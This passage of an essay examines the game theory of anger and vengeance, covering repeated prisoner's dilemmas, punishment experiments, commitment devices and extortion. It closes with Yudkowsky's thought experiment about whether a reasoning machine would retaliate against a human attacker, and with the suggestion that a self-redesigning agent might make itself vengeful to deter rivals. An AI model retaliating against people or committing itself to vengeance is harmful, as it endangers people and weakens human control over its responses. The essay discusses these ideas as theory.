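They keep taking turns punishing each other, and each earns an average of 2.5 a month instead of 3. *Path of intuitive compassion to transform conflicts into enduring peace and prosperity*, which compares the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Buddhist teaching, calls this a "death spiral".

Only another mistake can change the pattern. If the trader whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, they are at peace again. If the trader whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake, both will defect every month and earn 1 each, until a further mistake starts them alternating again. If all these mistakes are equally likely, the traders spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half of it alternating and a quarter of it both defecting. Their average is

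¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

In a long enough game, more careful traders get the same 2.25, because they start fewer quarrels but each quarrel lasts longer. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that when the chance of error e is small, players need about 1/e rounds to escape from a loop of this kind.

One entry in Axelrod's first tournament played tit-for-tat but defected without provocation one time in ten, in case the other program didn't retaliate. Against tit-for-tat, its first unprovoked defection made the two programs take turns defecting, and another, on the twenty-fifth move, locked them both into defection for the rest of the game. They finished with 241 and 236 points, whereas steady cooperation would have given them 600 each.

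Permanent retaliation does even worse when players make mistakes. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) simulates games in which players get repeated chances to revise a planned move before a deadline, and make a mistake 2 per cent of the time. With limited retaliation, their payoff hardly depends on the length of the game. With permanent retaliation, it falls steeply as the game gets longer, because a single mistake ends cooperation and is more likely to happen in a longer game.

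### Forgiveness and apology

One remedy is to forgive each defection with probability q. A partner who defects once gains 2 immediately. In the next round you retaliate with probability 1 − q, which lowers his payoff by 3 if he has gone back to cooperating. In a long game he gains nothing by defecting as long as 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so you can safely forgive up to one defection in three.

At that rate, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before someone forgives. Each trader loses 1.5 points per mistake, so if each makes one mistake in a hundred months, each averages about 2.97 points a month. A trader who forgave half of all defections would end quarrels faster, but his partner could profit by cheating him from time to time.

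In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) let 26 simple strategies compete in a version of the game where players take turns and sometimes make mistakes. The population settled into one of three states. In two, permanent defection or permanent retaliation took over and players rarely cooperated. In the third, several cooperative strategies coexisted, and the most common was one that punishes a defection once and then tries to cooperate again.

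Waiting for a second defection before retaliating is another way to tolerate mistakes. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) presents this rule as more forgiving than tit-for-tat and still resistant to exploitation. The rule placed twenty-fourth in Axelrod's second tournament, which is a reason to doubt that it resists exploitation. An opponent can learn to exploit a fixed allowance of free defections, but can't predict which defections a partner who forgives at random will overlook.

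An apology does better than random forgiveness because it helps to separate mistakes from cheating. Game theorists have studied a rule called contrite tit-for-tat, under which a player who defected by mistake accepts one round of punishment without retaliating. After the spoiled shipment, the traders earn 5 and 0, then 0 and 5, then return to 3 each, so the accident leaves each of them one point worse off. Guilt could serve this function in people. As Pinker explains Trivers's view, a wrongdoer who stands to lose all future help has an interest in making up for what he did and not doing it again. Victims look for signs that the guilt is real, since someone who makes amends only out of calculation may cheat again when he can get away with it.

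Contrition fails when the offender doesn't know he did anything wrong. If the second trader wrongly believes that a sound crate was spoiled, his retaliation looks to the first trader like an unprovoked attack, and each waits for the other to apologise. Occasional forgiveness helps because the traders don't have to agree about who started it.

Human anger seems to use more information than tit-for-tat does. *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) tested the bargaining theory of anger in 23 experiments across six cultures. People said they would be angrier at someone who harmed them for a small benefit than for a large one, and angrier if the offender had singled them out. Tit-for-tat would respond identically in all these cases. A victim who considers why the harm happened will start fewer pointless feuds. The experiments measured how angry people said they would be, not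 what they then did.

### Groups and the cost of punishing

Tit-for-tat is hard to use in a group. If three traders pay for a night watchman and a fourth doesn't, the three can retaliate by cancelling the watchman, but this hurts all four. They need a way to punish the fourth trader alone.

Economists study this problem with the *public goods game*. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), 240 students played the game in anonymous groups of four. Each student received 20 money units and chose how many to contribute to a common project. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, including those who had contributed nothing. Each unit therefore earned the group 1.6 units but returned only 0.4 to its contributor.

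In half of the rounds, the students then saw what the others had contributed and could punish any of them by paying 1 unit to take away 3. The table shows the effect punishment can have if three members contribute everything.

| | Fourth member | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth contributes 20 | 32 | 32 |
| Fourth contributes nothing | 44 | 24 |
| Fourth contributes nothing, and the others spend 2 each on punishing him | 26 | 22 |

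The fourth member gains 12 units by contributing nothing if nobody punishes him, and loses 6 if the others do. But each punisher gives up 2 units. The experimenters changed the groups after every round so that no two students met twice, so a punisher could never benefit if the free rider behaved better afterwards. In a discussion of such experiments, the philosopher Jon Elster (2005) points out that third parties might benefit, because the punished player may cooperate more with the next people he meets. Economists therefore call the punishment altruistic, even if the punisher acts only out of anger.

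More than four fifths of the students punished someone at least once. In about three quarters of the punishments, someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed less than average. In the last round that allowed punishment, more than three quarters of the students contributed at least 15 of their 20 units, while in the last round that didn't, about three quarters contributed 5 or less. Many students seem to have expected punishment, since contributions rose as soon as it became possible.

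The experimenters also asked the students to imagine putting in 16 units while two other members put in 14 and 18, then meeting the fourth, who had put in 2. On a seven-point scale of anger, 47 per cent chose 6 or 7 and another 37 per cent chose 5. Fehr and Gächter concluded from such evidence that negative emotions towards defectors are the immediate cause of the punishment. The evidence fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the students were rating an imagined meeting and the experimenters didn't vary the students' anger to test whether more anger led to more punishment.

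### Who pays to punish

Punishment solves the free-rider problem but creates another, because contributors gain by leaving the punishing to others. In the table, a contributor who does this earns 24, while those who punish earn 22. If higher earners have more offspring or more imitators, punishers should gradually disappear, and free riders should then return.

*The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003), by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and colleagues, offers an explanation of how punishers can persist. Suppose that in a group of 100, each contributor gives up 10 points, and each punisher gives up 1 point per free rider. A contributor ends up 10 points behind an unpunished free rider, however many free riders there are. A contributor who also punishes loses another 50 points if half the group free rides, but only 1 if one member does. So once punishment has made free riding rare, punishers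 do almost as well as contributors who never punish. A small advantage for cooperative groups over other groups can then be enough to preserve the punishers.

In Boyd and colleagues' simulations, groups sometimes came into conflict, and the more cooperative group was more likely to win and replace the other. Without punishment, this process sustained cooperation only in small groups, but adding punishment allowed it to do so in much larger ones.

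The argument better explains how punishment lasts than how it begins, because a lone punisher among 99 free riders would lose 99 units of payoff by punishing them. *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (2000) models how it could begin, and finds that people who punish at a loss to themselves can invade a population that has none. They don't take over, and in one simulation about 20 per cent of the population never reciprocates. Both models rely on a population divided into groups, some of which outlast others. That may describe early human societies, but agents with a different history would need another reason to punish at a loss to themselves.

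### When punishment makes things worse

In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues found that punishing was a poor strategy for the punisher. They had 104 students in Boston play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a three-in-four chance of another round. Some students could also pay 1 to make their partner lose 4. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings, because the punishments used up the gains. The students who earned most hardly ever punished. When a partner defected, they usually defected in return, as in tit-for-tat.

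This is evidence against costly revenge between two people, but it supports ordinary retaliation. It applies less to groups, where defecting in return also hurts everyone who cooperated.

In the 2002 experiment, punished students could not retaliate. The economist Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could punish those who had punished them, in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008). Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, contributions collapsed, and the groups earned less than groups that had no punishment.

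Some people also punish those who contribute the most. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports the results of the same public goods experiment in 16 cities. In places such as Boston and Copenhagen, people directed nearly all punishment at free riders. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they punished high contributors almost as much as low ones, perhaps partly in revenge for earlier punishments, and the threat of punishment raised contributions much less. Punishment of high contributors was more common where people more readily excused tax evasion and similar conduct, and where the rule of law was weak. If anger is a rule for enforcing cooperation, it depends heavily on people agreeing about what counts as a wrong.

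*The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) addressed the complaint that punishment wastes earnings by comparing groups that played for 10 rounds with groups that played for 50. In the short games, punishment cost about as much as it gained, or more. In the long games, groups that could punish earned more than groups that couldn't, because contributions stayed high and people seldom had to punish anyone. Punishment therefore doesn't always waste its gains, but the result doesn't show that it benefits groups in which punished players retaliate or punish cooperators.

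### When retaliation pays the retaliator

The members of those 50-round groups stayed together, so someone who punished a free rider in the third round could benefit for 47 more rounds. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, an earlier study by Fehr and Gächter, compared fixed groups with groups whose membership changed. People punished free riders in both, but contributions rose higher in the fixed groups.

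An agent that only calculates would also retaliate in many repeated games. If a partner will defect in every future round, defecting in return earns 1 a round and cooperating earns 0. Between two contrite players, a victim earns 5 in the punishment round by defecting and would earn 3 by cooperating, and both players cooperate afterwards in either case. The offender also has a reason to accept punishment, since losing one round restores a partnership worth 3 in every later round. If the chance of another round is at least two thirds, neither player can gain by departing from this rule, even after a defection. Two agents that calculate well could therefore keep this arrangement going without anger, though anger might help an animal that can't do the calculations.

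Calculating agents would have more trouble with plain tit-for-tat. After a partner's mistake, retaliating earns the victim 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while letting it go earns 3 in every round. Letting it go is better whenever w is above two thirds, which is also when the threat of tit-for-tat is strong enough to deter cheating. A calculating victim would therefore prefer not to retaliate, and a partner who knew this could cheat him. The students who punished strangers they would never meet again had even less to gain. Anger might help an agent in cases like these, where calculation cannot.

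## Anger and vengeance as a commitment to carry out threats

An agent gains nothing by punishing a stranger it will never meet again, but knowing that it would do so anyway may deter strangers from wronging it.

### Why it can pay to be unable to back down

Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people can gain by limiting their own choices. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, illustrate his idea with a general who burns the bridges behind his army. The enemy, knowing that the army can't retreat, may retreat instead. Similarly, a merchant can gain a lender's trust by signing a contract that exposes him to legal punishment if he fails to repay a loan. A house seller who flies into a rage at a low offer may get a better price than a calm one, if the buyer believes the seller would rather lose the sale than give in.

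This explains why it helps to be committed to a threat, but most people who face a thief or a cheat have no external way to commit themselves. Two economists, Jack Hirshleifer in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and Robert Frank in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), proposed that emotions such as anger provide the commitment.

Suppose ten thieves a year consider robbing the trader's warehouse. If they all know that he writes off stolen crates, all ten rob him and he loses $2,000. If he pursues every thief, each theft costs him $500 instead of $200, but there may be fewer thefts. He comes out ahead if fewer than four of the ten rob him, so his temper has to deter more than 60 per cent of them. If it deters all ten, he loses nothing and never has to pursue anyone.

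A review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books described an apparent paradox in the claim that calculating, selfish people would do worse than impulsive ones. The paradox goes away if we compare temperaments over the whole year instead of choices after a single theft. The trader would save $300 by staying at home after any given theft, but he may do better over the year if his temperament makes him unable to stay at home. If he could choose his temperament at the start of the year, he might choose a bad temper and then regret it after a theft.

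According to Collins, Frank argued that we evolved emotions, rather than the foresight to see the value of a reputation, because evolution builds on what is already there. On this account, our ancestors strongly preferred immediate rewards to later ones, perhaps because this was usually sensible, and emotions evolved to counteract that preference where it did harm. Suppose that chasing a thief costs $300 now and prevents $400 of losses next year. Someone who values next year's dollar at 60 cents sees a benefit of only $240 and stays at home. Someone who values it at 95 cents sees a benefit of $380 and gives chase. Anger would lead the first person to give chase too, despite the calculation.

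A patient machine wouldn't need anger for that purpose, but patience doesn't help with a secret, one-off theft, where there is no later benefit to wait for. If anger is useful to an agent that plans well, it must be because of cases like this.

### A trust game with a vengeful player

*Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) models such a case. A first player decides whether to trust a second. If she opts out, both get 0. If she trusts him and he cooperates, each gets 1. If he betrays her, he gets 2 and she loses 1. They meet only once, so he does best by betraying her. She foresees this and opts out, so both miss the gains from cooperation.

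Now let her take revenge. After a betrayal she can inflict any amount of harm h on him, and each unit of harm costs her c. When c is 0.25, she gives up one unit to take away four, which is the rate the Boston students faced in the experiment by Dreber and Rand. A player who cares only about her own payoff would never pay. A vengeful player also gets satisfaction from harming someone who has betrayed her, which Friedman and Singh write as v ln h, where v measures how vengeful she is. The logarithm means that each further unit of harm satisfies her less than the one before. After a betrayal she therefore chooses h to maximise

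−1 − ch + v ln h

One more unit of harm costs her c and adds about v/h to her satisfaction. She stops when the two are equal, at h = v/c. Her total spending on revenge is therefore c × v/c, which equals v.

Her satisfaction affects what she does but doesn't help her survive, so Friedman and Singh leave it out when they calculate how well she has done. In this method, which economists call *indirect evolution*, agents act on their preferences, while selection works on the material payoffs that result.

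Betrayal now leaves her with −(1 + v) and him with 2 − v/c. He would get 1 by cooperating, so he cooperates only if v is greater than c. This assumes, for now, that he can see v. The table uses c = 0.25.

| Her vengefulness, v | Harm she would inflict | His payoff if he betrays her | Her payoff if he betrays her | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | She opts out, and both get 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −1.2 | She opts out, and both get 0 |
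| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | She trusts, he cooperates, and both get 1 |

At v = 0.5, she gains one unit because she is willing to give up half a unit for revenge, and she never has to give it up. He gains too, because without the threat she wouldn't have dealt with him. At v = 0.2, he would still rather betray her and take the punishment. If she does end up at his mercy, she loses 1.2 instead of 1, because she also gives up 0.2 for revenge.

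That can happen because people make mistakes. In Friedman and Singh's examples, she may twist an ankle and have to depend on him after all, or he may mean to cooperate but oversleep. Suppose each of them does the opposite of what they intended 5 per cent of the time. Her average payoff is then as follows.

| v | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.045 |
| 0.2 | −0.055 |
| 0.26 | 0.843 |
| 0.5 | 0.831 |
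| 2 | 0.760 |

A mildly vengeful player loses about a fifth more than one who never takes revenge. Her payoff jumps once her vengefulness, v, passes 0.25, then declines slowly, because a more vengeful player gives up more to punish a partner who betrays her by mistake. If everyone can see how vengeful she is, she does best when she is just vengeful enough to deter betrayal.

The jump makes it hard to see how vengefulness could begin, because if it grew from nothing by small steps, its early carriers would have done worse than their neighbours. Friedman and Singh suggest that it may have started in small groups, where people met repeatedly and a little revenge added to the loss a betrayer already suffered when his partner left. Suppose a player permanently stops dealing with anyone who betrays her. If each round has a chance w of being followed by another, a partner who always cooperates expects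 1/(1 − w) in total. If she is not vengeful, a partner who betrays her gets 2 and nothing afterwards, so he cooperates only if w is at least one half. If she also inflicts 0.8 of harm on a partner who betrays her, he gets only 1.2, so he cooperates if w is at least one sixth. Mild vengefulness that is useless among strangers would therefore be worth having when the chance of meeting again is between one sixth and one half.

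Friedman and Singh cite a result that applies far beyond this one small game. Heifetz and colleagues (2007) showed that when others can observe an agent's preferences, some departure from pure self-interest almost always survives selection. This supports the idea that effective agents in a shared world would seldom simply maximise their own payoffs. But it doesn't establish which departure survives, and in some games it could be generosity or stubbornness instead of vengefulness.

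### Anger as a disappointed expectation

Friedman and Singh treat v as a fixed temperament, so their vengeful player responds to every betrayal in the same way. Human anger varies with what people had been led to expect. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, put expectations at the centre of their model. They define a player's frustration as the payoff she expected at the start minus the best payoff she can still get, or zero if she can still do as well as she expected. A frustrated player then values each action at

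own payoff − θ × frustration × other player's payoff

where θ is how prone to anger she is. The more frustrated she is, the more the other player's gain bothers her and the more she will pay to reduce it.

They apply this to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. In their small version, Ann can propose either a fair split of 2 each, which Bob accepts automatically, or a greedy split of 3 for her and 1 for Bob. If Bob cared only about money, he would accept the greedy offer because 1 is better than 0, and Ann would make it.

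Bob's response to the greedy offer depends on what he expected. Suppose he was sure Ann would be fair, and so expected 2. The greedy offer leaves him with at most 1, so his frustration is 1. Accepting is then worth 1 − 3θ to him and rejecting is worth 0, so he rejects if θ is more than one third.

| What Bob expected | Frustration after a greedy offer | Value of accepting | He rejects if |
|---|---|---|---|
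| A fair offer for certain | 1 | 1 − 3θ | θ is above 1/3 |
| Even odds, planning to accept either offer | 0.5 | 1 − 1.5θ | θ is above 2/3 |
| A greedy offer for certain | 0 | 1 | Never |

If Bob is prone enough to anger, the game has an equilibrium in which both players expect a fair offer. Bob would reject a greedy offer and leave Ann with 0, so she makes a fair one and he never has to reject anything. But there is also an equilibrium in which both expect a greedy offer. Bob isn't disappointed by it, so he accepts it, however hot-tempered he is. His anger protects him only while he expects a fair offer, so it is a rather unreliable commitment device.

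The model also predicts that Bob will be more likely to reject the same greedy offer if the fair one would have given him more, because the greedy offer then disappoints him more. A theory in which people care only about the final division of the money can't explain this. Battigalli and colleagues cite several experiments in which people's willingness to punish depended on what the other player could have done but didn't.

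In games of this kind, where a leader moves and a follower responds, they prove that a follower who is prone to anger earns at least as much money as one who isn't. The proof assumes that the leader knows how prone to anger the follower is. It also covers only two players, and a third can lose out. In one of their examples, Ann has one option that would give Bob 1 and Darryl 3, and another that would give them 2 each. She would earn more from the first, but Bob would be angry enough to leave all three with nothing, so she chooses the second and Darryl gets 2 instead of 3.

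### Whom to blame

People can get frustrated when nobody is to blame, and may then turn on whoever is there, which Battigalli and colleagues call *simple anger*. In another of their examples, a handyman hits his thumb with a hammer and may take it out on his apprentice. They also mention research which found that police receive more reports of husbands assaulting their wives when the local football team unexpectedly loses. Simple anger deters nobody, since the apprentice, for example, couldn't have prevented the accident.

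In a second version of the model, players blame only those whose actions made them worse off. The handyman leaves the apprentice alone, but Bob still rejects Ann's greedy offer, so the threat remains without the pointless violence. In a third version, players blame others only for what they intended. This seems fairer, but it removes the equilibrium in which Ann makes a fair offer because Bob is certain to get angry at a greedy one. In that equilibrium, Bob is sure that Ann plans to be fair. If she makes a greedy offer, he concludes that it was a mistake, forgives her and takes the money. Ann can foresee this, so she has no reason to be fair.

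The result depends on assuming that Bob never changes his mind about what Ann intended, whatever she does. Battigalli and colleagues themselves call this assumption questionable, and a real Bob would probably start to suspect her. Still, an agent that always finds an innocent explanation for being cheated can't deter anyone. Occasional forgiveness was useful in the repeated games because it ended quarrels that began by accident, but a one-time game has no later round in which to find out whether the cheating was an accident.

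### Threats between strangers

*Credible Threats* tests the frustration model with 294 participants, in pairs that changed after every round. In the simple version of the game, one player could share $20 or grab a larger part of it. Sharing gave her between $5 and $9 and left the rest to her partner. Grabbing would give her $10 more, but her partner could then either accept the remaining $1 to $5 or destroy all $20. In half of the sessions, the partner could send her a message before she chose.

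Players shared 58 per cent of the time in sessions with messages and 41 per cent in sessions without. Standard theory predicts no difference, because a partner who cares only about money will accept whatever is left. The content of the messages also mattered, as these figures from the simple version show.

| Message | First player shared | Partner punished after a grab |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to punish | 66% | 43% |
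| Anything else | 46% | 18% |

People who made threats were more than twice as likely to punish as people who sent other messages. According to the theory, this is because a threat raises the sender's own expectations. Once he has told the first player what will happen if she grabs, he expects her to share and is more frustrated when she doesn't. The players' reported beliefs fit this explanation, since partners who sent threats expected more sharing and were more likely to plan to punish.

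The experimenters didn't assign threats at random, so part of the difference may simply be that people who already intended to punish were more likely to say so. Once a player had grabbed, partners punished about 30 per cent of the time in sessions both with and without messages. That comparison is also hard to interpret, because messages changed which players went on to grab. The experiment gives good evidence that threats deter people who could safely ignore them if everyone cared only about money, but weaker evidence that making a threat causes the anger that backs it up.

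Partners were also much less willing to punish when it cost them more. In the simple game without messages, they punished 65 per cent of grabs when it cost them $1 and only 8 per cent when it cost them $5. Few people seem to get so angry that they would punish at any price, as people usually do in stories about blind rage.

### Feuds and accidents

The trust game makes vengeance look better than it often is, because the game ends after one act of revenge. Suppose instead that it continues, both players have v = 0.5, and each regards the other's revenge as a new wrong. He betrays her, which leaves her with −1 and him with 2. Her revenge leaves them with −1.5 and 0, his retaliation with −3.5 and −0.5, and hers in turn with −4 and −2.5. Each full exchange lowers both payoffs by 2.5. Neither will stop, because both are committed to answering every wrong, which is what makes their threats credible.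 If they had foreseen this, he might never have betrayed her, but a feud can also start by accident, and two committed agents then have no way to end it.

They could avoid the feud if he accepted that he deserved the first punishment. But many people don't accept that they deserve punishment, as players showed when they retaliated in Nikiforakis's experiment.

Even without a feud, the vengeful player loses out when her partners make mistakes. In Friedman and Singh's main example, c = 0.5 and v = 2, so each act of revenge lowers her payoff by 2 and her partner's by 4. With mistakes 5 per cent of the time, her payoff averages 0.760. A player who never took revenge would average 0.855 if partners treated her equally well, so players have a reason to look vengeful without being so. The vengeful player loses the other 0.095 by punishing people who meant to cooperate. If v were 18, this loss would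 cancel everything she gained from trusting people.

The danger grows with the size of the threat. An agent that gains 1 per round from deterrence, and would lose 1,000 by carrying out its threat, breaks even if accidents trigger the threat once in a thousand rounds. If carrying out the threat would destroy the agent, it would have no later rounds in which to make up the loss. A calculating agent could call off the threat at the last moment if it decided it had made a mistake, but being able to do so would make its threat less credible.

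### Extortion

Bob's anger in the ultimatum game gains him 1 unit at Ann's expense and creates nothing, whereas the threat of revenge in the trust game protects a bargain that benefits both sides. The same commitment could also get Bob more than a fair share, because anger in the model depends on what a person expected, and a bully may expect a great deal. Suppose Bob has come to expect 3 of the 4 units, and Ann offers him an even split. His frustration is 1, and accepting is worth 2 − 2θ, so he rejects the offer if his proneness to anger, θ, is more than 1. That is three times the θ he needed to reject the greedy offer, because he gives up more by rejecting an even split and Ann loses less. But if his θ is that high and Ann knows it, she does better to give him the 3 units.

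Reed and DeScioli tested whether an angry face helps with unreasonable demands. They had people play the ultimatum game online for a dollar. Before making an offer, each participant saw a written demand and a short video of the other player, who was really an actress with either an angry or a neutral face. When she demanded 70 per cent, people offered more on average if she looked angry. When she demanded half, her expression made no difference. Reed and DeScioli's explanation is that people already believed she would turn down less than half, so looking angry didn't make that threat more believable. The stakes were small, and the actress never had to choose between a real offer and nothing.

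President Richard Nixon hoped to use anger in this way. Collins's course on behavioural economics quotes him saying that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he was so obsessed with communism that nobody could restrain him. He called this his "Madman Theory". Whether such a performance convinces anyone depends on how easily people can fake a temper. The payoff calculations above assume that nobody can, although Friedman and Singh's full model lets players misjudge how vengeful a partner is.

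Extortion works less well as more people try it. Imagine a population whose members meet in pairs to divide $100. Some are committed to getting at least $70 and the rest are flexible. A committed player gets $70 from a flexible one and nothing from another committed one. A flexible player gets $30 from a committed one and $50 from another flexible one. If a share x of the population is committed, a committed player averages 70(1 − x) and a flexible player averages 30x + 50(1 − x). The committed do better only while x is below 40 per cent. At exactly 40 per cent everyone averages $42, which is $8 less than if nobody were committed, because 16 per cent of meetings are between two committed players and end with no deal.

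In this population, an effective agent need not have such a disposition, since the flexible players do just as well as the committed ones, partly because they give way. A commitment to refuse less than half doesn't have this problem, because two players who both insist on half can always agree. The argument is therefore better at explaining why agents might all come to defend a recognised share than why they might all become aggressive, though it also needs them to agree on what that share is.

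### From a disposition to an emotion

In the trust game, an agent that will spend more than c on revenge does better among strangers than one that won't, even though each act of revenge is a loss. This holds if others can see how the agent will respond to betrayal and adjust their behaviour to it, and if mistakes and counter-revenge are rare enough. The result concerns a disposition to retaliate, and Friedman and Singh say their main results need only that harm and cost both rise with v over a wide enough range. They think of v as a person's susceptibility to anger, but it could equally be the penalty in a contract or a rule in a program that other programs can read.

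The argument also supports vengeance more directly than anger that subsides when the wrongdoer makes amends. Suppose the trader finds half of all thieves and calms down as soon as a thief returns the crate. A thief then keeps a $200 crate half the time and loses nothing the other half, so theft earns him $100 on average. To deter him, the trader has to take more than $200 from each thief he finds, on top of the crate. An agent that wants only to put things right therefore deters thieves poorly unless it nearly always catches them. It could deter them better by demanding extra compensation, without wanting the thief to suffer.

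The frustration model comes closer to a functional emotion, because a particular kind of situation triggers a state that changes what the player wants. But the state consists of a subtraction and a multiplication, which a program could carry out without interrupting anything else it was doing. In people, anger also affects performance. Battigalli and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and Imas in which some players could anger their opponents by making them stay in the laboratory to do boring tasks. The angry opponents did better at a contest of strength and worse at one that required clear thinking. For an animal about to fight, that may be a reasonable trade. An agent that needed only to keep its threats credible would not benefit from thinking less clearly, unless that was what stopped it from changing its mind.

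## The view that these emotions depend on a social and evolutionary past

A vengeful temper may benefit an agent, but the agent won't have one unless something produces it. In people, natural selection produced it over many generations of living in groups. Some theorists conclude that a mind with a different origin would have no tendency to get angry, however useful anger has been to people.

### Why a machine might not hit back

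The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) gave an early and detailed version of this view in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. A person punched in the nose gets a rush of adrenaline, makes fists and may hit back without thinking. He imagined punching a machine that could reason but had no such reflexes. The machine would turn its attention to the unexpected event, and nothing more would happen automatically.

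It might then consider how to prevent another punch. To do that, it has to change something in the chain of causes that led to this one.

| Link in the chain | What the machine could try | What it must understand first |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has a motive for damaging it | Remove the motive | What he wanted and why |
| He decides to punch it | Change his decision | That he did it on purpose, and how he makes decisions |
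| His fist reaches the place where its nose is | Stand somewhere else | Only where the fist landed |

A very inexperienced machine would try to avoid the punch by moving its own nose, the only part of the causal chain it understands and controls. A more experienced one would realise that the fist would follow its nose, and would focus on the attacker's mind instead. Yudkowsky imagines this machine asking whether it ought to punch itself in the nose from time to time. When it learns that this wouldn't help, it politely asks the attacker to stop wanting to punch it.

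Hitting back could work by changing the attacker's decision, but a machine starting from scratch would have little reason to think of it. The direct effect of a punch is just to injure the human, which doesn't protect the machine's nose. Yudkowsky calls hitting back "an incredibly nonobvious solution" and compares it to changing your shirt when you hear a fire alarm.

The machine would first have to realise that the attacker meant to do damage, and that he meant to damage *it*. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who hates technology removes one gigabyte of memory from a machine that needs at least 512 gigabytes to control a city's traffic. The machine can work out that traffic will get worse, but it has no obvious reason to think the vandal was aiming at the machine rather than at its memory or the traffic. People divide the world into persons without effort, but a machine whose programmers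 keep rewriting its parts might not treat itself as a single thing that others can wrong. Without that idea, it can't be angry in the sense used here. It might get closer if it played chess, where whatever helps one player hurts the other, and then noticed that the vandal was treating it like an opponent.

Knowing about tit-for-tat would give the machine the idea of hitting back but wouldn't justify it, because the machine would still have to ask what it would gain. Yudkowsky's answer is deterrence, which works only on attackers who take retaliation into account, so the machine also has to know that people do this. It also has to consider the onlookers, who might tolerate a punch from a person but want to destroy a machine that threw one. Yudkowsky suggests that one of the programmers could punch the attacker instead, which would deter people just as well without turning the crowd against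 the machine.

The thought experiment makes a good case that retaliation doesn't come automatically with the ability to reason. It is less convincing about *effective* agents, since most of the machine's difficulties come from inexperience. Yudkowsky accepts that a machine well beyond human intelligence would already understand hostility and retaliation. Even a young machine would need to work out the reasoning only once and could then repeat it in a fraction of a second.

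### A plan or an urge

Yudkowsky mainly argues that a machine might choose to retaliate but wouldn't feel a need to. He gives two reasons why people have an urge to retaliate where a machine would have a plan. Evolution works through small changes, and it produced the urge long before any animal could reason about deterrence. Brains are also slow, with connections that he says run at 200 steps a second, so they have to prepare responses in advance. A processor that runs two billion steps a second is fast enough to reconsider each time.

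Yudkowsky thinks a machine that could rewrite itself would almost certainly decide against making retaliation a reflex, and would go on retaliating only when that served its goals. He guesses that a reflex would make its response between 0.01 and 1 per cent faster, but the machine would then sometimes retaliate when doing so damaged its other goals.

This comparison leaves out the main benefit that Hirshleifer and Frank claimed for anger, which was deterrence rather than speed. If the machine ran the warehouse, it would stay flexible and avoid unprofitable pursuits, but those pursuits might have kept thieves away.

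Yudkowsky does recognise this benefit in friendship. He thinks any sufficiently intelligent agent, whatever its goals, would form alliances with its rough equals because they can harm it and have things it wants. But people also stay loyal to friends who are no longer useful. He suggests this loyalty evolved partly because people could tell loyal friends from fair-weather ones and preferred the loyal ones. In his view, other minds wouldn't arrive at this loyalty by reasoning about their goals, so evolution or a programmer would have to supply it.

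Like this loyalty, vengeance persists when it no longer benefits the agent. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, we should expect ordinary retaliation from many kinds of agent, but vengeance only from those that evolution or a designer had made vengeful. This reasoning is weaker for an agent that can redesign itself. If its rivals could see the result, it would have a reason to make itself vengeful before anyone robbed it, just as people had a reason to be loyal friends.

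### Adaptations and the conditions that produced them

The thought experiment rests on a principle that Yudkowsky takes from Tooby and Cosmides, who describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers". An animal acts on tendencies, such as hunger, that helped its ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those tendencies still help.

He illustrates this with an imaginary creature that benefits from turning other numbers into 67. Its ancestors acquired one reflex at a time, such as adding 7 to 60, 5 to 62 and 4 to 63. When the creature meets 61, it adds 8 and gets 69. This error makes sense if the creature has only a collection of reflexes and evolution hasn't yet produced the right one for 61, but it would be baffling if the creature were trying to reach 67. If 68 became the best number, its descendants would have to change their reflexes one by one. Someone who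 kicks a vending machine for keeping their money behaves a little like this creature, since punishment can't deter a machine.

A trait's usefulness explains why an agent has it only if some process favours useful traits and passes them on. A machine has no ancestors who lived in groups, so anyone who argues that it would have anger because anger is useful must also explain how it would acquire anger.

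Yudkowsky applied the same principle to upbringing in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. The title comes from an old television story about an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. The hero removes the lever that controls this ability and takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it was connected to.

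An inherited mechanism determines how a child responds to kindness and cruelty. An animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather is more complicated than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and grow the coat in response. But someone who sees only the weather change and the coat grow may think the cold alone explains the coat. Similarly, people who return hatred for hatred need a mechanism that detects hatred and responds to it. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI wouldn't resent low status or ill treatment unless its programmers wrote that response into it.

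That conclusion depends on how engineers build AI. Today they train large networks on examples and rewards, and can't always predict what responses will result. The lever argument still shows that something in the training would have to produce resentment, but it no longer rules out this happening by accident.

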